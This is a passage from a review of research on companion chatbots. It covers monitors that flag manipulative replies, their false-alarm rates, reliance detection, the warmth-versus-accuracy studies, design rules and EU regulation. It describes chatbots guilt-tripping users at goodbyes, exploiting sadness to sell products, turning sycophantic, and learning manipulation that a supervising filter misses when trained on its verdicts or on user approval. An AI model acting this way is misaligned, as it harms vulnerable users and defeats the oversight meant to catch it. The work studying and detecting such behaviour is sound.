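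Each test conversation was one text message and one text reply. The sympathetic reply to the student and the later mention of the sticker set would both look harmless if read separately. A supervisor would have to connect them to notice that the chatbot was using her sadness to make a sale.

### How often would a warning be right?

In the test, 38 of SHIELD's 60 warnings were right, or 63%. That share would fall if harmful replies were rarer, because there would be more harmless replies to trigger false alarms. If p is the share of replies that are harmful, then:

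Share of warnings that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Many of the test prompts were meant to provoke bad replies, so 12.9% of the replies were harmful. If that share were 1% in ordinary use, and SHIELD's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 100 out of 10,000 replies would be harmful and SHIELD would catch 59 of them. It would also flag about 505 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only 59 of its 564 warnings, or about 10.5%, would be right.

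| Share of replies that are harmful | Harmful replies caught, per 10,000 replies | False alarms, per 10,000 replies | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 766 | 444 | 63% |
| 5% | 297 | 485 | 38% |
| 1% | 59 | 505 | 10.5% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 509 | 1% |

Catching more harmful replies would not make SHIELD's warnings much more reliable. If SHIELD caught all 100 harmful replies in a set of 10,000, a prevalence of 1%, it would still raise 505 false alarms, so only 16.5% of its warnings would be right. For half of the warnings to be right at its present sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 94.9% to 99.4%.

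Someone who exchanged 50 harmless messages with a companion chatbot in an evening would receive two or three false warnings, and would probably soon stop reading them.

A supervisor doesn't have to check every reply, though. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of five companion apps, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes were manipulative. If SHIELD were as accurate on those replies as in its own test, about 87% of its warnings would be right. A company or regulator could make the same detector far more useful by running it at moments when manipulation is common, such as goodbyes, cancellations and upgrade offers.

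### Do warnings change what people do?

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisor model during live conversations. The 150 US participants used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten of the 28 turns, the chatbot had instructions to use a questionable tactic, such as flattering the participant, favouring one hotel or claiming to remember the smell of bread. A separate model, Llama 3.3, checked each turn. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a warning whenever Llama detected a tactic.

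The researchers had chosen Llama 3.3 from nine models because it agreed with the script on 92% of turns in a trial. Agreement fell to about 80% in the experiment itself. On average, Llama missed 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised 4.4 alerts on the other 18 turns, for a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 75%. GPT-4o didn't always follow the script, so some of these apparent errors may have been correct judgments. But two human coders found a tactic in only 2% of the unscripted turns they checked, which suggests that most of the extra alerts were false.

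Imperfect warnings still changed people's choices. Participants without warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, while those who received warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. In one choice, half of the participants without warnings picked a hotel with a worse rating and a higher price than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings.

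A more demanding warning, which required participants to type a response before continuing, did not work better. These participants followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Explaining the tactics in advance reduced the figure to about 60%, but the reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants could also flag messages they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. So people resisted the chatbot's recommendations more often, but didn't become measurably better at spotting its tactics. The barking may have made them warier of everything the chatbot suggested. If so, they might have rejected good advice too, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured only whether people followed the manipulative recommendations. Each group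 also had just 30 people, and planning a trip is very different from talking to a companion chatbot.

Warnings could also give reasons. In the prototype interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a panel highlights the manipulative words in a reply, names the tactic and describes a possible hidden incentive. With a similar panel, the student might read that the hug could be part of an attempt to sell her stickers. This would be more useful than a warning without an explanation, but a conversation often contains little evidence of a company's motives, so the suggested incentive could be wrong even when the warning is justified.

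### Detecting reliance in the user's messages

Nguyen and colleagues examined users' behaviour instead of the chatbot's. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as turning to the AI for comfort or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. It separately lists 35 kinds of harm, including distress, loss of autonomy and damage to other relationships. Annotators applied the taxonomy to 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations that 110 adults donated. The researchers left out conversations that were entirely role-played stories.

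At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, although only 9.8% of users' messages contained one. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure doesn't mean that this share of these people relied on a chatbot too much. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, as one user did by asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Only 12 conversations showed harm, so at least 60 of the 72 that contained these behaviours showed none, but people may have suffered harm that they never mentioned to the chatbot.

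A detector for these behaviours would have a different target from SHIELD. One woman told her companion chatbot that talking to it had brought her relief, and the chatbot had encouraged her to seek support from people too. A reliance detector might flag her messages even though the chatbot had behaved well. It could also miss a chatbot pressuring a new user who does not yet depend on it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours, using different instructions, examples and combinations of models. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one configuration met their standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. This is promising, but choosing the best of many configurations on the same data tends to overstate how well they would work on new conversations.

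The models detected no cases of the other two behaviours, which were saying that one doesn't need to talk to anyone else and compulsively returning to the chatbot. These come closest to the "exclusive" and "compulsive" reliance in the researchers' definition. They were also the rarest, with five examples of one and one of the other, so the test provides little evidence about whether models could learn to detect them.

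The base-rate problem applies here too. The researchers tested each detector on sets in which one message in five contained the behaviour, but emotional dependence on the AI, one of the more common behaviours, occurred in only about 1.4% of users' messages. Suppose that, on such a test set, a detector catches 80% of the messages showing dependence, and 80% of the messages it flags are true cases. At a rate of 1.4%, fewer than one in five of the messages it flags would be true cases. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the negative test examples to show other signs of reliance, which are easy to confuse with the target behaviour.

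### Why single messages are not enough

A companion chatbot that replies "I'm here for you" every time a lonely user mentions cancelling plans with friends may help to isolate her, even though each message is kind and harmless on its own. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that safety systems respond to behaviours that recur and combine, such as dependence together with deference and distress, rather than to isolated signs.

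The detectors don't yet track long-term change. Each one classifies a single message, with up to five messages before and after it for context. The donated conversations also contain limited evidence about such change. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median was only about two and a half hours.

Repetition can also make a chatbot's manipulation easier to detect. Suppose one companion in 100 answers every goodbye with emotional pressure and the other 99 never do. With SHIELD's accuracy, a companion that triggers one warning has about a 10.5% chance of being the manipulative one. If its next reply to a goodbye triggers another warning, the chance rises to about 58%. This assumes errors on the two replies are independent, which is optimistic because a harmless habit of speech could trigger a false warning every time.

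### From film scripts to chatbots

Most research on detecting manipulative conversation has studied people manipulating one another. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three students judge whether each contained manipulation. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.60 out of a possible 1.

On the dialogues where all three agreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 72.4% of the time after seeing a few examples, and a version of Llama 2 trained on the collection was right 76.8% of the time. However, about 69% of these dialogues were manipulative, so a program that called all of them manipulative would have done nearly as well.

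GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and the researchers noticed that it tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation. A detector with this weakness would work poorly in companion apps, because the reply that kept people talking to Jessie the longest was a friendly hint about "one more thing".

Wang and colleagues also ran into the base-rate problem when they used GPT-4 Turbo to search a large set of film dialogues for manipulative ones to include in their collection. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and agreed that only 464, about a third, were manipulative.

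Later datasets use less theatrical material. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) takes its 220 conversations, often among several people, from reality shows because films rely on familiar tropes. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) adds 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with hesitations and interruptions included. Both should help detectors handle natural speech, but a companion app is unlikely to sound like people arguing on a reality show.

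*CogManip* tested chatbots and used a language model to score how manipulative they were. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.459 with people's scores across 1,680 dialogues, after the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits. The squared correlation is about 21%, which leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained. The paper calls the result strong evidence of consistency and cites an extremely small p-value, but a p-value that small mostly reflects the large number of dialogues. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the corresponding correlation was 0.57.

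People agree more when researchers ask a narrower question. The two coders who checked the conversations for AI Watchdog had an agreement score of 0.78 on whether a turn contained one of five defined tactics, though the researchers had scripted these tactics to be fairly obvious. The median agreement for the behaviours and harms in the Taxonomy of Relational Risks was 0.76. A supervisor model might therefore do better if developers replaced "Is this manipulative?" with questions such as "Did the chatbot try to delay a user who had said goodbye?" However, it would miss any tactic the questions didn't cover.

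### Listening for manipulation

A transcript doesn't capture a hurt tone of voice, so a supervisor for a speaking chatbot might need to process audio. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to turn dialogues from *MentalManip* into audio, then tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts sound. It flagged 34.8% of 250 manipulative clips and wrongly flagged 17.8% of 90 harmless ones. Random guessing would flag both kinds at about the same rate.

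The model seems to have relied on obvious qualities of the voice. It labelled about half of the manipulative clips it caught as intimidation and another 30% as persuasion or seduction. It also gave the persuasion or seduction label to nine of its 16 false alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest it was responding to stern or warm delivery. If so, a supervisor like this could flag a companion for comforting someone in a warm voice. The researchers had also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro but left it out of the main test because it flagged too many harmless clips, often when a voice sounded agitated.

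Human listeners also found the task hard. Student volunteers judged 100 of the dialogues, half of them originally labelled manipulative. Their judgments matched the original labels 72% of the time when they read the text but only 56% of the time when they listened to the audio, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The people who assigned the original labels had only read the scripts, so the labels may not be right for the spoken versions. The synthetic voices may also have made the manipulative lines unconvincing, and real voices could give quite different results.

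Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) added video in *What People Choose Not to Say*. They collected 29,480 short clips from films and recordings of social-deduction games, in which players hide their roles. A model had to decide whether the speaker was disclosing everything, withholding something, letting a secret slip, inventing facts, evading a question or countering a challenge. The best model without special training had an average F1 score of 0.24 across the six categories, and training on the clips raised the best score to 0.39.

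Withholding is probably the most relevant of the six to a companion app, which might recommend a product without mentioning that someone had paid for the recommendation. Training reduced the share of withholding that the best model caught from 47% to 16%, even though the model got better at spotting invented facts and evasive answers.

The test is deliberately difficult because each clip lasts at most 12 seconds, whereas the people and programs that labelled the clips had the whole film or game, including facts the speaker was hiding. Two students who had the same evidence agreed at 0.78. Bian and colleagues note that a clip alone may not contain enough information to identify the right answer, so better video analysis wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A paid recommendation poses the same problem, because the chatbot's voice and face don't reveal the payment.

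Some detection research uses the term "emotional manipulation" differently. In *Towards Attribution of Generators and Emotional Manipulation in Cross-Lingual Synthetic Speech* (2025), it means that software has changed the emotion in a recording, for example from neutral to angry. Detecting this could help to expose a faked recording, but it can't show whether a chatbot is manipulating its user, because a companion chatbot's voice is synthetic even when the chatbot is honest.

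No study seems to have tested a detector on a chatbot's stickers together with the conversation around them. SHIELD and AI Watchdog process only text, so they would miss a sticker of a crying bear unless someone described it in words.

| Detector | Material | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases left alone | Warnings that would be right if 1% of cases were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | Single chatbot replies | 59% | 95% | 10.5% |
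| Llama 3.3 in AI Watchdog | Scripted tactics in live chats | 87% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama 2 trained on *MentalManip* | Film dialogues as text | 84% | 62% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Film dialogues as synthetic speech | 35% | 82% | 2% |

The detectors were tested on different material, so the table can't show which is best. It does show how much false alarms matter when manipulation is rare. AI Watchdog's model caught a much larger share of its targets than SHIELD did, but a far smaller share of its warnings would be correct.

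### Who would run the detector?

The company that runs a chatbot is in the best position to supervise it. The company already has the conversations, can block a reply before the user reads it, and knows what it trained the chatbot to do. But it may profit from the behavior the detector flags. Ben-Zion and colleagues expect many companion companies to resist systems like SHIELD because their business depends on keeping users engaged. They also point out that a supervising model slows down conversations and costs money to run.

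A reluctant company could install a supervisor but make it ineffective. Shortening SHIELD's instructions to just the names of the five harms would halve its sensitivity, and the company could still truthfully advertise a safety system with 97% specificity. If the company used the supervisor's verdicts in training, the chatbot might learn forms of manipulation that the supervisor misses, as happened with the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

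Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a minimum standard, such as requiring a supervisor to halve inappropriate content and leave 90% of appropriate content alone. SHIELD would meet this standard. But if 1% of replies were harmful, a supervisor that barely met it would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct warning. A standard would also have to specify the test material, or companies could choose conversations that suited their own supervisor.

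Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for an independent monitor that doesn't share the chatbot company's incentives. Their prototype is for a browser extension, which could in principle watch any chatbot a person uses on a website. But an outside monitor can't inspect the chatbot's hidden instructions or rewards, so it has to infer manipulation from the conversation.

Today's detectors may be more useful to independent auditors than to individual users, because an auditor can average out the errors across many replies. On the companion app PolyBuzz, 59% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative, while Flourish had none. If SHIELD were as accurate on these replies as in its own test, it would flag about 74 of 200 replies from PolyBuzz and about 10 of 200 from Flourish. An auditor could easily tell the two apps apart, even without knowing which individual warnings were right. Auditors could also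 avoid reading anyone's private conversations by using test accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

Protecting a particular user requires reading her conversations, which may cover her health, her sex life and her family. The people she mentions have not agreed to this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for reliance could itself become surveillance, and that companies could reuse the results to personalise a chatbot or increase engagement. A list of users who have begun to depend on their companions would be as useful to a sales team as to a safety team.

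Mistakes can also do harm. Someone who values her companion may be upset or insulted by repeated warnings that the relationship is unhealthy. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence for more severe responses. If a user shows a few signs of deference, the chatbot might ask what she thinks before giving advice, but an automatic detection alone should not be enough to cut off her access or alert another person.

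Running the detector on the user's own device would avoid sending her conversations to another company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with publicly available weights partly for this reason, although their prototype still ran on the researchers' server. A model small enough to run on many personal computers might be sufficient. Ben-Zion and colleagues write that one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched their larger supervisor's detection rate, but a table in their supplement lists its sensitivity as 50% instead of 59%.

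Even if it runs on her own device, a supervisor that looks for patterns over months has to store some record of those months. It could delete the conversations and keep only a count of the warnings, which would reveal much less if someone else got hold of the device. But then no one could check whether the warnings had been right.

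## Should chatbots be designed to show less empathy?

A supervisor model has to pick out harmful replies after a chatbot has written them, but designers could prevent some of those replies by changing how the chatbot responds to feelings. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) take this idea furthest in *Computer says "No"*, arguing that chatbots should not try to regulate people's emotions at all and that empathetic replies are therefore "deeply morally problematic".

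### The case against soothing people

Curry and Cercas Curry's main argument is that painful emotions are useful. Anger and grief tell people what they value, and anger can also push them to act. If a manager denies a woman a promotion because of her gender, a colleague's anger might lead him to write a letter of complaint. A chatbot that calmed him down could leave the injustice in place. They call this kind of technology an "emotional pacifier".

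Knowing when to calm someone requires knowing whether their feeling is justified. Pride in a nephew's maths result is unjustified if he cheated, as is fear of tsunamis based on a belief that the waves cause genetic mutations. Justified anger can still be unwise if its target is holding a gun. A friend would also consider the person's character, and might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for herself. In Curry and Cercas Curry's view, chatbots understand too little to make these judgements, and nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for a bad one.

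A student's misery about an exam might lead her to revise differently next time, or it might be out of all proportion. A chatbot that sends a hug after her first sentence doesn't have enough information to distinguish between the two.

Better emotion recognition wouldn't answer this argument. Language models match writers' own emotion labels more closely than strangers do, but the label "sad" doesn't show whether the sadness is justified. Asking what happened would help more. Friends often lack the full story too, but they can ask before they decide how to respond. The argument is therefore strongest against chatbots that soothe users automatically. The point about responsibility is weaker, because a company can answer for its chatbot's replies even though the chatbot can't.

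### What a cold reply could cost

Any reply to a distressed person can affect her, even one that shows no empathy. If the student writes that she feels awful and the chatbot answers only with the resit dates, she may feel worse than before she wrote. Yet Curry and Cercas Curry treat a lack of empathy as harmless. They write that if a chatbot's question fails to have its intended emotional effect, the failure is ethically inconsequential.

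The most alarming example is the companion chatbot that answered "Goodbye" to a user's suicide plan. A plain reply with a crisis line number would have been far better, so the example shows the danger of ignoring distress more than the need for a sympathetic tone.

Chatbots can also respond badly to distress. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which sometimes directed people to crisis services without answering their question. Someone frightened about a symptom needs the answer at least as much as someone who is calm.

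The benefits of a sympathetic chatbot are harder to estimate. People in a low mood tended to feel better after a session with PAIR, but they might have recovered anyway. Curry and Cercas Curry concede that validating people's emotions may help in psychotherapy and education. This is a large concession, since many people already use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support.

Users' own choices also count against a ban. Shi, Fang and colleagues found that most people who had typed to an AI about an emotional experience would choose an AI over a stranger next time. If someone asks a chatbot to help her calm down, the worry that it is soothing her without good reason is much weaker. But wanting comfort doesn't mean she also accepts a sales pitch.

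### Does warmth make a chatbot less accurate?

Sympathy might still do more harm than good if it made chatbots less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained each model on these replies and compared it with its original version.

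The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This increase was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

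| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a sign of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

If 1,000 sad people each asked one of these questions, the warm models would mislead about 119 more of them than the original models would. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages for the four tasks range from 4.9 to 8.6.

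A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response". Such an answer can be dangerous even if no one intends it. The 2025 version of the paper also warns that bad actors could use empathetic systems to exploit vulnerable people.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

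Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They trained two versions of each of three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. On the four benchmarks both teams used, the warm version scored lower than the other in only four of twelve comparisons. Both versions of Llama, for example, fell from 74% to 65% on a test of common misconceptions. They conclude that the main cause of the declines was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

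This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. The newer study trained only small models, which may lose abilities more easily during training, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger ones. The newer study also provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. On its sycophancy test, Llama gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time before any training, so it had almost no room to get worse.

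Both results are consistent with the view that warmth is risky when a company adds it carelessly. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also trained models to use a direct tone for maths, a firm one for correcting false beliefs, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. The share of Llama's answers that resisted sycophancy rose, but only from 3.7% to 9.6%. In almost every comparison, the models that matched their tone to the task also scored lower for empathy than models that used a warm tone for everything.

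Warmth may also affect safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training made models easier to trick into giving harmful replies. They reduced the problem by training on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming answer. Ordinary warm conversations may contain too few examples of staying kind while refusing to give in.

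### Telling support from a show of warmth

A chatbot can sound caring and still be poor company. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference. They had 28 models each hold 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in English and 500 in Chinese. To make these users realistic, they trained the model that played them partly on real people's messages to chatbots.

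Each simulated user has things to reveal at three levels of depth and a rule for when to reveal them. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. If the chatbot recognises that marriage feels to her like handing over control of her life, she says more. If it gives the warmer-sounding reply that she and her fiancé will be so happy, she withdraws because the reply brushes her fear aside.

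Language models from three companies then score the conversation on ten abilities. Some are familiar, such as recognising emotions and respecting boundaries. A simple warmth score would miss others, such as staying with someone's uncertainty without rushing to fix it, or gently questioning her harsh judgement of herself. This partly answers Curry and Cercas Curry's objection, because a chatbot can score well on these abilities without trying to make every bad feeling disappear.

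GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 practically tied for the top score in English, at about 8.2 out of 10, while the lowest score was 4.3. Three of the bottom five models were designed for role-play, which suggests that playing a character well doesn't make a chatbot supportive. Even the best models were comparatively weak at challenging people and helping them manage emotions. None typically reached the deepest level of disclosure within 20 turns.

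A warm tone also hid mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.78 out of 1 for its abilities, but 0.55 after deductions for harmful behavior. Empty encouragement and forced positivity were among the most common faults across the models.

Nobody yet knows how well these scores match human judgement. Liu and colleagues report correlations of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English, but these are between two rounds of scoring by AI judges. The researchers acknowledge that they have no human or counsellor baseline and have not tested agreement with experts. The judges also favoured models from their own companies. The team used a statistical correction to reduce this bias, but the judges' three companies still made the top five models in English. Those models may be the best, but confirming that would require independent human ratings.

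Rewarding a chatbot for getting people to open up has another problem. Liu and colleagues distinguish disclosures that a chatbot has earned from those it has not, and suggest using the benchmark's measures as a reward in training. A company that wanted people's secrets could use the same reward. The interviews by Cao and colleagues showed that people already share more with a chatbot that seems empathetic. If a chatbot became better at earning trust, the company would need stricter limits on what it could do with what people disclosed.

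### Keeping the sympathy and removing the pressure

Designers can make a chatbot warm without having it do whatever it takes to keep a user close. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* distinguishes outcome harms from process harms. An outcome harm is a bad result, such as an eating disorder that develops after a chatbot persuades someone to diet. A process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, and it can occur even if she ends up no worse off. The paper recommends paying more attention to process harms, partly because outcomes vary so much. For example, counting calories might help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

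The paper then links process harms to specific chatbot features. Mirroring can build trust, claims of emotional dependence can make a program seem like a social partner, and stored personal details can make its arguments more persuasive. A designer can change one of these features without removing the others. The paper lists remedies as future work, including instructions against manipulation and classifiers to detect it.

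Several narrower rules follow from this approach, but researchers have tested few of them on people.

| Design rule | Evidence so far | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a goodbye | People left sooner after a plain farewell than after any manipulative reply | Yes, after one short chat |
| Don't claim feelings or needs | A plea that the chatbot needed the user delayed people's departure | Partly, with one plea |
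| Limit the memory of confidences | Stored details can make persuasion more effective | No test found |
| Don't reward engagement in training | Experiments with simulated users show that rewards can produce manipulation | No test found |
| Match the tone to the task | Mixed results on benchmarks | No test found |

The rule that a chatbot should accept a user's goodbye is the easiest to defend. The user loses nothing, because she can always come back, and an auditor can check compliance with test accounts. The wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to goodbyes, which shows that a companion app can follow the rule.

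A ban on claiming feelings would still allow a chatbot to say "That sounds hard" but not "I'll be lonely without you". *OpenAI Signals New Focus on Emotional Impact of AI Conversations* reports that OpenAI is designing ChatGPT not to encourage the perception that it is alive. The ban would prevent pleading, but not hinting at "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, because it involves no claim to feelings. The ban also might not make people confide less, since most of the users Cao and colleagues interviewed already doubted that AI could care.

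Limiting memory involves a harder trade-off. A chatbot that forgot the student's exam would be less useful when she returned to talk about the resit. CompanionBench gives credit for remembering earlier conversations but penalises references that feel like surveillance. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* likewise finds little harm in personalisation by itself, such as suggesting a break from work to someone with a history of burnout. A company could therefore let the chatbot use the student's confidences to support her, but keep them out of its advertising and sales systems and let her delete them.

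The reward used in training may matter most, because it can undermine the other rules. A chatbot rewarded enough for extra time in the app would go back to sending crying bears to people who say goodnight. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit them, but this leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial. Removing engagement from the reward is not enough if users' ratings remain, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate users from their approval alone. Engagement can also shape a chatbot after training, if a company tests several versions and releases the one that people use most.

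### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety problem and has published the most detailed figures on it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, using a definition of unhealthy attachment that clinicians helped write. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

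OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update that October. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Language models graded the replies. OpenAI had built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the figures don't show how often unacceptable replies occurred in ordinary use.

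The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a smaller improvement in a different comparison. Outside experts examined more than 1,800 replies on sensitive mental health subjects and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI now also tests longer conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.1% of replies about emotional reliance were acceptable for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. Small differences per reply can still add up over a conversation. If errors were independent, 20 replies would include at least one failure about 55% of the time with the newer model and 20% with the older one. Real errors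 probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. For users under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of emotional reliance among teenagers.

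These tests concern overreliance more than manipulation, so a chatbot could pass them and still steer a user towards a purchase. They also measure what the chatbot writes, not whether users become less dependent or spend more time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that Anthropic has described a "warm relationship" with users as one of its aims for Claude. CompanionBench, an outside benchmark, compares how Anthropic's models handle such relationships. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 shows that a company's general aims don't guarantee similar behaviour across its products. But the benchmark's users are simulated, so it can't show how a warm relationship with Claude affects real people.

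OpenAI studied real use of GPT-5.6 Sol in online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm, even though the model had done significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm test. OpenAI gives no figures for these experiments and says it will investigate why the results differ.

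## What do laws require, and do they cover emotional images and voices?

OpenAI writes its own tests for emotional reliance and decides what to do when a model does badly on them, whereas laws can impose duties that a company did not choose. The EU, China and a growing number of US states have passed or proposed rules that affect companion chatbots, but these rules regulate quite different things. Some prohibit manipulation only if it causes serious harm. Others prohibit a specific behaviour, such as delaying a user who wants to leave, and many mainly require a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

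### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU has no law specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. The closest is the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

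A regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. This helps with chatbots that learn manipulation by accident, although a company could still argue that such a technique was not "purposefully" manipulative. The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. If the student pays a few dollars for a set of hugging bears, that is hard to call significant harm, even if the chatbot exploited her sadness to sell them.

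The Act's preamble mentions psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, so harm can meet the threshold without a large financial loss or a physical injury. However, BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which draws on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, finds that the ban is of limited use against companion apps. It is uncertain which practices count as manipulative, and the "significant harm" test often excludes psychological harm.

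A related provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold, and loneliness is not on the list. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the EU requires of systems that read emotions

The AI Act also bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, a company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act scheduled the duty to inform people to start on 2 August 2026.

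The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If a companion app reads the student's expression through her webcam, the company has to tell her. This duty does not apply if she types that she feels awful and a language model infers sadness from the sentence, because the meaning of typed words is not biometric data.

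The rule therefore covers voices and faces, which were a worse guide to emotion than words in the tests of EmAvatar. A company could drop the webcam, avoid the notice and still often tell from a user's words that they are sad.

The rules also depend on where the system is used. A school's tutoring program may not infer a pupil's frustration from her face, but a companion app on her phone at home may, if the company tells her. All of these rules concern the emotions a system reads and do not restrict the sad face or hurt voice it produces in reply.

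### The Italian fine against Replika's maker

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company that makes Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The authority had ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka added later were still flawed.

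None of these findings concerned emotional manipulation, so a company could fix all three problems and still have its chatbot plead with users to stay when they say goodbye. Privacy law can limit a chatbot's use of what people confide in it, but BEUC considers the GDPR difficult to apply to language models in practice.

### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that deals more directly with relationships between children and chatbots. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms by themselves, but it would regulate chatbots through their design.

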